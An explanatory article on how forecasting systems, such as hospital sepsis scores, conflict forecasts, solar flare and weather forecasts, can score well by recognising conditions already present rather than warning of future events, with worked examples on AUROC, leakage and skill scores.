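# When forecasting systems succeed by detecting the present

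## Predicting an event and recognizing a condition

A forecasting system uses the information available at one moment to estimate the probability of a later event, such as a patient developing sepsis, fighting breaking out in a country, or a language model going wrong before it finishes its answer. Developers usually test such a system on past cases and report a single accuracy figure. A high figure can come from signs that precede the event or from signs that it has already begun, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. *Recognition* means scoring well on a prediction task by identifying a condition that already holds at the moment of prediction. A *warning* is an alarm, or a raised probability, that comes before the event begins.

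A hypothetical patient is recovering from bowel surgery. At 02:00 on Monday an infection begins, and nobody notices. At 10:00 her doctor finds her confused and suspects an infection. The doctor orders blood cultures at 10:30, and a nurse gives the first antibiotic at 11:30. By 18:00 her kidneys are failing and she meets the formal definition of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. A coder finalizes the diagnosis for the bill only after she goes home, ten days later.

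If the patient's infection began at 02:00, a risk score's alarm at 01:00 would be a warning by any definition. An alarm at 06:00 would detect the infection before the doctor did, and would still be a warning of the organ failure to come. By 14:00 the antibiotics are already running, so an alarm then would give the ward no new information, yet an evaluator who dates sepsis from 18:00 would credit it with four hours' notice. An alarm that depends on the billing code only repeats the diagnosis. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for language model failures, separating classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way and warning before it starts.

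### Onset, prediction time and lead time

All these verdicts depend on the *onset*, the moment an event begins under a stated definition. For this patient, the onset is 18:00 if sepsis begins with organ failure. *Lead time* is the interval between a warning and the onset, so by that definition the 06:00 alarm has a lead time of twelve hours.

The current clinical definition, Sepsis-3, leaves the timing of that moment open to dispute. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Hospital records don't measure suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from what doctors do. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) looked for a culture followed by an antibiotic within 72 hours, or an antibiotic followed by a culture within 24 hours. The event that the system has to predict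 therefore includes the doctors' reaction.

Some researchers date the onset of sepsis from organ failure, some from suspicion of infection, and some from whichever comes first. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) trained the same three kinds of model with each definition, using records from a Boston intensive care database. They compared the models by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best model reached 0.869 when onset was dated from suspicion of infection, compared with 0.832 for organ failure and 0.829 for the earlier of the two.

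Much of the gap comes from which patients were excluded, rather than from the models picking up the doctors' mounting concern. Cohen and colleagues left out patients who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, and which patients those are depends on how onset is defined. Once they removed the same patients throughout, the best model's advantage in predicting suspicion rather than organ failure halved, and that of the other two models shrank by about four fifths.

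Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that records cannot show precisely when a biological condition, such as an infection, began. For example, creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, can lag the loss of function by hours to days. They suggest using an observable event to estimate when clinicians became aware of the condition instead. A note recording a doctor's suspicion is the closest match, but doctors write such notes late and inconsistently. A test order has a clear timestamp but may reflect routine screening. Treatment usually comes later, and a diagnostic code may lag by days.

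Yang and colleagues also propose a way to time an alarm relative to the course of the illness. Reviewers see the record only as it stood at successive times, and judge at each one whether a departure from normal recovery had become recognizable. An alarm no later than their last "no" counts as anticipation. If the alarm falls between the last "no" and the first "yes", it is uncertain whether it came before the departure became recognizable. An alarm after the first "yes" but before the clinicians' first recorded sign of suspicion counts as recognizing a present condition sooner than the clinicians did on record. A simple split between early and late alarms would miss this last category. Yang and colleagues did not test the proposal on data.

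*Prediction time* is the moment at which a system makes its forecast, and the system may not use information that arrives later. A score computed at 06:00 may use the 05:00 temperature but not the 10:30 blood culture. Lauritsen and colleagues add an observation window, the period before prediction time that the inputs come from, and a prediction window, the period in which the event must occur. Developers may also leave a gap between prediction time and the prediction window.

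Lauritsen and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by framing the same sepsis task in four ways, using data from 19,976 Danish hospital admissions, and training five algorithms on each framing. In one framing, they set the prediction time exactly 12 hours before onset for septic patients and 12 hours before a random moment for everyone else. The best AUROC was 0.906. The best AUROC was 0.756 when forecasts came every six hours, 0.747 when they came every six hours once the organ failure score had risen above zero, and 0.779 when they came whenever staff carried out a bedside assessment.

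No ward could use the version that scored 0.906, because nobody knows that a patient is 12 hours from onset until onset occurs. That model also treated high blood oxygen as a sign of coming sepsis, which is medically backwards. The unrealistic framing inflated scores unevenly, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. With forecasts every six hours, the algorithm behind the 0.906 fell to 0.566, while another, XGBoost, fell only from 0.777 to 0.756.

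*At-risk cases* are those in which the event has not begun at prediction time but still could. The surgical patient is at risk of organ failure at 06:00 but no longer at 20:00. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) distinguishes whether a disease episode is active today from whether a new one will begin within three to seven days. For predicting new episodes, the at-risk cases are the days with no active episode. The same algorithm had a higher AUROC when trained on today's status than when trained on new episodes, although its alarms for current disease sometimes also gave useful warning of a new episode.

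A *backtest* asks a system to forecast, from a past date, events whose outcomes the tester already knows: in 2026, say, to forecast the 2024 US presidential election as of March 2024. Where the forecasts are probabilities, testers often use the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Neither the Brier score nor AUROC depends on when the event began, so cases in which it began yesterday count the same as cases in which it will begin tomorrow, unless the tester removes the cases that have already begun.

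### Three routes to a good score without foresight

In the simplest case, the condition is already present and the inputs show it. At 20:00 the patient's blood results already show kidney failure, so a score built on those results will rank her high for "sepsis during this admission" without predicting anything. A persistence baseline explicitly relies on the present condition by forecasting that things will stay as they are now.

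Sometimes someone else has already recognized the condition, and the inputs record their reaction. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. The order itself indicates a higher probability of a heart attack, before any result arrives. For white blood cell counts, a test requested at an unusual hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result. The paper cites a finding that patients with a normal count from an unusual hour were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count.

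To test how well such traces predict outcomes, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million US admissions using only demographic details, provider information and the first day's billing charges, without vital signs or laboratory results. The models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay.

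Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these scores close, and infer that models with full records may also be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. The inference is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. Going from 0.89 to 0.95 more than halves the share of pairs in the wrong order, and two models can reach similar scores from different information. The comparison was also uneven in both directions, because the billing models came from 973 hospitals rather than two but often had much less than 24 hours of data per patient. The experiment does set a baseline, because a score of 0.89 for mortality doesn't show that a hospital model adds anything to what can be inferred from the staff's actions.

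The remaining route is *leakage*, in which a system being tested receives information it would not have had at prediction time. The tester already knows the outcome, and some trace of it gets into the inputs. Diagnostic codes are the clearest case, since coders finalize them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only these codes, from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, to train three standard models to "predict" which patients died there. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The most predictive codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

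Ramadan and colleagues built that model to illustrate the problem, and nobody would deploy it. But they also reviewed 100 published prediction studies that used the same public database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single admission, 37 used codes from that admission as inputs, despite explicit warnings in the documentation. It is unknown how common this practice is in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders are less able to check.

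Leakage can also come from the way a tester selects cases. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes how researchers commonly cut septic patients' records off at onset but keep other patients' records through to discharge. Patients tend to come off a ventilator near discharge, so in these data that event marks a patient as one who never became septic. The framing that placed every forecast 12 hours before onset has a similar fault. Testing on later data doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) attributes the very high AUROC of a model for new cases of hypertension to leakage, even though its developers had validated it on the following year's records.

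Leakage disappears in live use. A model that relied on the code for brain death, for example, loses its advantage immediately, because that code does not exist while the patient is alive. But visible illness and doctors' reactions are also in the live record, with correct timestamps. A score that draws on them can do as well in the hospital as it did in the publication, and the hospital may take this as proof that the score predicts events. A live trial is therefore a good test for leakage but a poor way to tell whether a score is only recognizing a condition that is already present.

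This is why Yang and colleagues insist that checking for leakage is not enough. An order for a lactate test may be legitimate input at 14:00, but it cannot help a doctor who does not yet suspect a problem. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) also says that avoiding leakage takes more than a "no time machine rule". Researchers do not all use the term "leakage" in the same way. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* counts antibiotics started for sepsis as a possible leak, while Yang and colleagues would classify them as existing clinical judgment if they were in the record when the model ran. The disagreement mostly disappears once a developer specifies when the score will be used. For example, if doctors are to use it before they suspect anything, the antibiotic order will not yet be in the record.

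A score that relies on other people's reactions has practical drawbacks even when every timestamp is right. It performs worst where nobody has reacted yet, which may be the understaffed ward that needs it most. It can also mislead doctors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe one who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal, while the model's risk estimate stays high because the test was ordered. How much a deployed score depends on such reactions has to be measured, and researchers have examined the sepsis score of the records company Epic most closely.

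### Nowcasting

It is legitimate to use current data to estimate current conditions. Economists and meteorologists do so openly and call it nowcasting. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines it as predicting "the present, the very near future and the very recent past". Economists need it because official statistics are slow. The first official estimate of US or British GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area's appears two to three weeks after that. Surveys and monthly figures on industrial output come out sooner, and a nowcasting model combines them to estimate GDP for the quarter that is under way or has just ended.

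Varian and Choi did the same with search queries in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2009). Searches for cars in the first weeks of March may help to estimate March car sales, whose official figure arrives only in mid-April. They wrote that whether this counts as prediction depends on what one means by "predict", and proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present".

In public health, the missing information is how many cases have already occurred. Reports arrive late, so the counts for the latest days are always too low. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) use past reporting delays to estimate the final counts. If four cases have been reported for a given day, and reports by this point usually make up 40% of the final number, the estimate is 4 / 0.40 = 10. Health agencies in the United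 States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands use similar methods.

These nowcasts differ from a misleading sepsis score in what is claimed for them. The 14:00 alarm would be unobjectionable in a product that ranks patients already under treatment by how sick they are. It becomes a problem when the vendor offers it as early warning, or when an evaluator counts the four hours before the formal definition is met as time gained. Stating the horizon also makes a method's limits easier to see. Bańbura and colleagues report that both institutional and statistical forecasts of GDP clearly beat a naive assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, above all for the current quarter. This suggests that much of the apparent skill in forecasting growth is skill in estimating how the economy is doing now.

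An earthquake alert can be both a detection and a warning. According to the US Geological Survey page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, an early warning goes out after an earthquake has started, and no one can yet predict the date, place and size of one. The alert detects an earthquake that is already happening, but it also gives towns that the shaking has not reached a warning of seconds to tens of seconds.

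## How current conditions raise a forecasting score

In an invented example, a forecaster has to predict which of 1,000 regions will be at war next month. Today 100 are at war and 900 are at peace. Each war continues into the next month with probability 0.9, and each peaceful region falls into war with probability 0.01. Many things people try to forecast in practice also start rarely and tend to last once they start. In a typical month, 90 of the wars continue and 10 end, while 9 new wars begin and 891 regions stay at peace.

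The simplest persistence baseline is the rule "same as now". It correctly forecasts the 90 continuing wars and the 891 regions that stay at peace, for an accuracy of 98.1%. Because it never forecasts a change, it misses all 9 onsets and will miss every onset in other months too. Almost any forecast of a rare event looks good on accuracy, and even predicting peace everywhere would score 90.1%. This is one reason researchers often prefer AUROC. The rule's AUROC is about 0.95.

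### The pairs behind an AUROC

Next month 99 regions will be at war and 901 at peace, which makes 99 × 901 = 89,199 pairs with one region from each group. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which a system gives the higher score to the region that will be at war, with a tie counting as half. "Same as now" gives every region at war today the same high score and every other region the same low score, so two regions in the same state today tie.

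| Positive case | Negative case | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Credit for "same as now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing war | Lasting peace | 80,190 | 89.9% | 1 |
| New war | Lasting peace | 8,019 | 9.0% | 0.5 |
| Continuing war | War that ends | 900 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| New war | War that ends | 90 | 0.1% | 0 |

Weighting each credit by its share of the pairs gives the AUROC:

$$0.899 \times 1 + 0.090 \times 0.5 + 0.010 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 0 \approx 0.949$$

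About 90% of the pairs compare a continuing war with a lasting peace, and anyone who reads the news can rank those. Only 9% compare a new war with a lasting peace, and these pairs test whether a forecaster can foresee new wars. A *pooled score*, one figure computed over all cases, therefore changes little when that ability improves. If the forecaster learned to rank every new war above every lasting peace, the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.95 to 0.99. A more realistic system that ranked 80% of those pairs correctly would score 0.976. A system that ranked every new war below every lasting peace would be worse than useless as a warning, but it would still score 0.90 as long as it recognized the current wars.

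The pooled figure also depends on how many wars are under way during the test. With the same monthly probabilities, "same as now" would have an AUROC of 0.91 if 5% of the regions were at war rather than 10%, and 0.97 if 30% were. The rule will therefore score better when tested in a decade with more wars. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) covers the general case, with any number of groups, and stresses that a ranking of systems by pooled AUROC applies to one particular mix of groups.

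This effect occurs whenever an event is common in one group and rare in another and the inputs reveal the group, even if the data involve no time or persistence. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a simple example in which a square is divided into two parts, with points scattered evenly within each part but more densely in one. Over the whole square, the horizontal coordinate predicts where points lie with an AUROC of 0.73. Within the two parts, the AUROCs are 0.47 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

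### Scoring the at-risk cases alone

The most direct fix is to exclude the 100 regions already at war and score only the other 900. "Same as now" predicts peace for all 900, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. Accuracy is still uninformative, because that forecast would be right 99% of the time.

Medical statisticians have long used landmark analysis, in which the researcher picks a moment, keeps only the patients who have not yet had the event, and studies what happens to them afterwards. Bansal and Heagerty (2019), in *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods*, point out that a landmark result averages over everything from the chosen moment to the end of the study, so it can hide that a marker predicts events well in the first year and poorly in the fifth. They therefore favor comparing, at each point in time, the patients who have the event then with those who are still free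 of it.

This remedy leaves few positive cases. With 9 onsets among 900 regions, a system that guessed at random would get an AUROC between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of months. Pooling several years of data narrows that range, but less than it would if the months were independent, because the same regions keep recurring.

The at-risk cases can also be a mixture. Suppose that 50 of the 900 peaceful regions had a war that ended within the past six months, and that 5 of the 9 new wars break out there. Ranking those 50 regions above the rest gives an AUROC of 0.75 on at-risk cases alone. This ranking provides real warning, but it requires only a list of recently ended wars. A developer who reports 0.75 on onsets has to show that the system does better than ranking regions by that list.

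In *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, Camporeale and Berger (2025) compared 26 years of official US daily forecast probabilities with the solar flares that occurred. For X-class flares, the strongest kind, the next-day forecasts had a pooled AUROC of 0.87. Camporeale and Berger also scored the forecasts separately for days that followed more than 30 flare-free days. With any probability of 5% or more counted as an alarm, the forecasters caught 56 of the 66 flares that ended these quiet periods, but 1,257 of their 1,313 alarms were false.

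Camporeale and Berger call these results concerning, and they are for an astronaut planning a spacewalk. But they don't show that the forecasts lack foresight. A flare followed about 4.3% of the alarms and only 0.2% of the days without an alarm, which is a large difference for such a rare event. Part of that difference may come from distinguishing busy years of the 11-year solar cycle from quiet ones, which would be another case of the mixture problem.

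The forecasts did much worse in the three days after an X-class flare. At a 5% threshold, they raised the alarm on 150 of the 151 days with another flare, but also on 576 of the 614 days without one. The forecasters were in effect reporting that the Sun had just been active. Camporeale and Berger had chosen 5% because it worked best over all days, and a higher threshold would presumably have produced fewer false alarms during active spells. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the 0.87 that the alarms separated flare days from quiet days far better after a long calm than just after a flare.

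Scoring only at-risk cases tests how well a system forecasts onsets, but not endings. An astronaut needs to know when the danger will pass as well as when it will begin. In the war example, scoring only at-risk cases would leave out the 10 wars that end, so they need a separate score.

Evaluating a system separately on peaceful and warring regions does not show whether its scores are comparable between the two groups. An aid agency that has to put all 1,000 regions on one list needs them to be. Movahhedrad and colleagues proved that one scoring method can beat another within every group and still lose once the groups are combined. They then examined 35 measures of a language model's uncertainty about its answers on four question-answering tasks. Among the 595 possible pairs of measures, they found 66 in which one measure won within every task but lost under some mix of the tasks.

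### Skill and the choice of reference

Another remedy keeps all the cases and changes what the evaluator compares the forecast with. A *skill score* is the share of a reference forecast's error that a system removes:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{reference}}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. The error can be any measure for which lower is better, such as the Brier score.

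Suppose the forecaster gives every region now at war a probability of 0.9 and every peaceful region 0.01. These are the true probabilities, and they depend only on a region's current state. The regions at war contribute 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 to the total squared error, and the peaceful ones contribute 900 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 8.91. Dividing the sum by the 1,000 regions gives a Brier score of 0.018. The usual reference forecast gives every region the overall base rate, here 9.9%, and has a Brier score of 0.099 × 0.901 = 0.089. The skill is therefore about 0.80. A paper could truthfully report that the system removes 80% of the error, although the forecaster has only looked up which regions are at war today. Against a reference that also uses the current state, the same forecast has zero skill.

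Meteorologists encountered this problem decades ago. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands, one warmer than the other, where nobody can predict the weather and the best possible forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. When they pooled simulated records from both islands and scored forecasts of above-zero temperatures, the Brier skill and the skill based on AUROC were both positive, and both grew as the difference between the climates increased. For example, if the event happened on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, forecasting those two frequencies would have a Brier skill of 0.64 against always forecasting the pooled frequency of 50%.

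The effect is also substantial in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of winter rainfall forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, which measures how well forecast rain matches observed rain after allowing for hits expected by chance. Pooled over the country, the score was about 0.415. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often heavy rain falls there, scored each group and averaged the results. They recommend scoring each group separately where there are enough data, and checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting the method. With few data, the frequency estimated for each group becomes unreliable, and the comparison can err in either direction.

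In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) starts from the principle, which he says is generally accepted, that the reference for a skill score should be the most accurate naive method. The usual candidates are persistence and climatology (the long-run frequency). But a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts get lower skill scores when measured against it. Meteorologists had known this for about 30 years by then, and Murphy was surprised at how little it had affected their practice.

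In the war example, forecasting "same as now" with a probability of 100% or 0% gives a Brier score of 0.019. The forecast of 0.9 and 0.01 scores 0.018, a skill of about 6% against persistence. Both forecasts use the same information, so the gain comes entirely from hedging. The forecast of 0.9 and 0.01 is also Murphy's weighted average. With these monthly probabilities, the share of regions at war would eventually settle at 1 in 11, and putting 89% of the weight on the current state and 11% on that long-run share gives exactly 0.9 and 0.01. A developer may therefore beat plain persistence by a few percent just by allowing for the fact that some wars end.

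Whether the official solar flare forecasts beat simple baselines depends on the measure. Camporeale and Berger conclude that they do not outperform baselines such as persistence, and on some measures this is right. For X-class flares, if only a probability of at least 50% counts as a forecast of a flare, the official forecasts caught 8% of the flare days and persistence caught 21%. But on AUROC, the official forecasts scored 0.87 and persistence scored 0.60. Plain persistence gives only a yes-or-no forecast, which puts it at a disadvantage on any measure that rewards graded probabilities.

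The official forecasts' advantage shrinks when they are compared with a better baseline than persistence alone. Camporeale and Berger also averaged persistence with simple statistical forecasts that use only the sunspot number and the count of flare-free days. For M-class flares, the second-strongest class, that average reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the official forecasts. For X-class flares, the strongest, the difference was larger, with 0.80 for the average and 0.87 for the official forecasts. The official forecasters probably add something for the strongest flares and very little for the weaker ones.

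Some fields routinely compare forecasts with a stronger reference. Solar power forecasters use "smart persistence". Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022), in *Omnivision forecasting*, explain that this method assumes the clouds will stay as they are but adjusts the sunlight for the time of day, so a system earns no credit for predicting that the Sun will rise. The US National Hurricane Center compares its storm track forecasts with those of a statistical model that combines past storm behavior with the storm's current motion. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, note the objection that this baseline is a poor guide to how hard a storm is to forecast. They answer that its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the center's own 24-hour errors, though only 23% at 120 hours, and they accept that it is less useful for judging a single storm.

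Even a skill score measured against the strictest simple reference doesn't show which changes a system can predict. In the war example, regions already at war account for half of the error that remains after using the current state. A system that predicted every ending but no onsets would remove that half and score 50%. Measuring skill at predicting onsets requires separately scoring the cases where an onset is possible, with the reference restricted to the same cases.

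### Skill against lead time

Persistence is hardest to beat when forecasting the very near future, because little has had time to change. Paletta and colleagues observe that at shorter horizons, almost nothing happens in more of the cases in a data set, and these cases can dominate the average error and obscure the rare sharp changes. Averaging over all horizons hides this difference between short and long forecasts, so forecasters often plot skill against lead time. Meteorologists measure lead time up to the moment being forecast, whether or not an event begins then.

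In *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured such a curve for rain over Mumbai. They trained a neural network on radar observations from the 2023 monsoon to predict the next 12 radar images, 7.5 minutes apart, from the latest scan. The persistence baseline repeats the latest image unchanged. The errors below are in dBZ, the unit of radar echo strength, and the formula above converts them to skill.

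| Lead time | Persistence error | Model error | Skill of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 2.315 | 3.411 | −47% |
| 31 minutes | 4.310 | 4.275 | 1% |
| 54 minutes | 4.801 | 4.416 | 8% |
| 85 minutes | 5.461 | 4.746 | 13% |

The latest radar image is a much better guide than the model to conditions 7.5 minutes ahead. The two perform equally well at about 31 minutes, and the model is better at 54. Users most need to know when the model overtakes the image, which an average over the whole period would not have shown.

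It is less clear what the model has learned to do after the crossing. A frozen image soon becomes wrong just because rain moves. A harder baseline would shift the current echoes along in the direction they are moving. Sunil and colleagues ran such a forecast, but they used it only to compare how much fine detail each method preserved and left it out of the error curve. Their results therefore don't show whether the model can predict storms forming and dying or mainly accounts for their drift.

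The model's images also become blurrier as the lead time grows. At 90 minutes it predicted strong echoes over only about half the area they covered. Blurring lowers the average error because, when a storm's location is uncertain, predicting moderate rain over a wide area produces less error than predicting heavy rain in the wrong place. The same hedging beat "same as now" by 6% in the war example, and its advantage grows with lead time. Six months ahead, with the same monthly probabilities, a region now at war has a 54% chance of being at war and a region now at peace has a 4.6% chance. Forecasting those figures has a skill of 26% against "same as now", up from 6% at one month, though the forecaster still knows only today's state. Skill can therefore rise with lead time because the baseline is getting worse. By six months even the overall base rate is slightly more accurate than "same as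 now", so Murphy's choice of the more accurate of the two as the baseline changes with lead time.

*From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (Partio, Hieta and Laine, 2026), a study of cloud forecasts for Scandinavia, goes further in separating changes in the clouds from their drift. It compares its model with a baseline that moves the current clouds along, using the 20% of test cases in which the clouds changed most over 12 hours. Four hours ahead, the model's squared error was about a third lower than the baseline's. This is better evidence of foresight than beating a baseline that assumes the clouds stay still. But the researchers could identify these cases only after seeing how the clouds had changed, which a forecaster can't do. The selection also leaves out cases in which the clouds changed little, where a model may have predicted changes that never came.

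Cangialosi and colleagues report that the hurricane center's average track error in the 2025 Atlantic season was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and grew steadily with lead time. Skill relative to the baseline still rose, from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at 48 and 60 hours, because the baseline's error grew faster. These figures cover only storms that existed both when the center made the forecast and at the time it was forecasting. The center verifies its predictions of new storms separately.

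The same separation would show that the forecaster in the war example cannot tell which peaceful regions will go to war. Suppose an evaluator tested it only on the 900 regions at peace today. At horizons of one, two and six months, it would give every region the same probability of going to war. Its AUROC would therefore be 0.5 at every horizon, including six months, where its skill against persistence had reached 26%.

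## Hospital risk scores re-examined by time of prediction

Hospital sepsis scores raise the same question as the war forecasts. Patients who are already septic are easy to rank, and ranking them correctly raises a pooled performance figure. Epic Systems builds a prominent sepsis score into its medical records software, which serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version, from 2018, is a regression formula that converts a patient's record into a number from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, so the number can reflect a doctor's decision to treat as well as the patient's condition.

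### The Epic score before treatment begins

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the score on 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis, by either of two official US definitions, occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers represented each stay by its highest score, because an alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold. They then varied the time after which scores no longer counted.

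| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who were septic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Flagged" means the score reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of septic stays, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, so the bottom row describes the usual situation. In that row, 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

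Counting only scores from before the blood culture was ordered lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while counting only those from before fluids were ordered lowered it to 0.61. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The result for fluids is less informative because that cutoff left most records almost unchanged. Only 28.5% of septic patients had fluid orders, typically four minutes after they met the criteria.

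Kamran and colleagues conclude that the score does not help identify patients before clinicians do, and they suggest that it relied on clinicians' suspicions. The second claim is harder to establish because an earlier cutoff also gives the score less data. Septic patients' records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria.

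Kamran and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They divided the septic stays into five groups by number of orders and found that the score did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap narrowed as orders increased. They also built a comparison model without clinicians' orders, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

A model without access to the orders lost 0.09, while Epic's lost 0.15. Epic's reliance on orders therefore explains perhaps 0.06 of its drop, and the rest would probably have happened to any model working from earlier records. This estimate is rough because nurses' scores may also partly reflect their suspicions.

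### The trouble with highest scores

Suppose the hospital replaced the model with a random number generator that produced a new number every 20 minutes. Patients who stayed longer would get more numbers, so they would tend to have higher maximums. The median stay in Michigan was 268 hours for septic patients and 86 hours for the others. With those stays, a septic patient would have a higher maximum than a non-septic patient 76% of the time. But septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. If the septic patient's record stopped at 5 hours and the other patient's ran to discharge, the septic patient would have the higher maximum about 5% of the time.

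Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the distortion is much smaller than this, but it would be in the same direction, making the 0.87 too high and the 0.62 and 0.47 too low. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 hints at this distortion, because a score with no information should have an AUROC of 0.5.

All this assumes that the non-septic records ran to discharge, which is not stated in the article's main text. The published percentages suggest that they did, since roughly a fifth of non-septic patients appear to have reached the alert threshold in all three analyses, and that share should have been lower in any analysis that used shorter records. Before treatment, the alert therefore flagged about the same proportion of septic and non-septic patients, although the septic patients had far less time to trigger it. The score may have contained some early signal that is not reflected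 in the 0.47.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) illustrates how large the distortion can be. The researchers took a different model, trained on intensive care records from Boston, and applied it to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. They compared patients' highest scores, first with the non-septic records at full length and then with each one cut at a time taken from a septic patient. Cutting the records raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and by 0.04 on Boston patients held back from training. When the researchers looked only at the last hours before onset and left out patients with short stays, the same matching lowered the AUROC.

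If the Michigan figures needed a correction of 0.08, the AUROC before treatment would be about 0.55. That is still poor, but it would no longer be evidence that the score had no predictive value. The 0.62 would need a correction too, so there might still be a drop between the two figures. Four out of five septic patients had triggered no alert by the time a clinician acted, and that finding does not depend on the non-septic patients.

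### Version 2 of the score

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the software had generated in real time.

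For each system, Wong and colleagues computed the AUROC before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and again before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The lead times below are medians for septic patients flagged at a threshold that caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | Median stay without sepsis | AUROC before onset | AUROC before clinicians acted | Lead time before onset | Lead time before clinicians acted |
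|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.7 days | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 1.0 days | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

Version 2 clearly improves on the original, which had an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.84 before onset on the same patients and performed worse before clinicians acted. The small fall in AUROC is the best evidence so far that Epic's score can give some warning before doctors respond. But AUROC is an insensitive measure of how much clinicians' reactions contribute. In Oregon it fell by only 0.03, while the median lead time shrank by two thirds.

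Some features of the test favored the score. The score was live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that the old version had already been triggering alerts. They also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. This removed 10% to 30% of septic cases, depending on the system.

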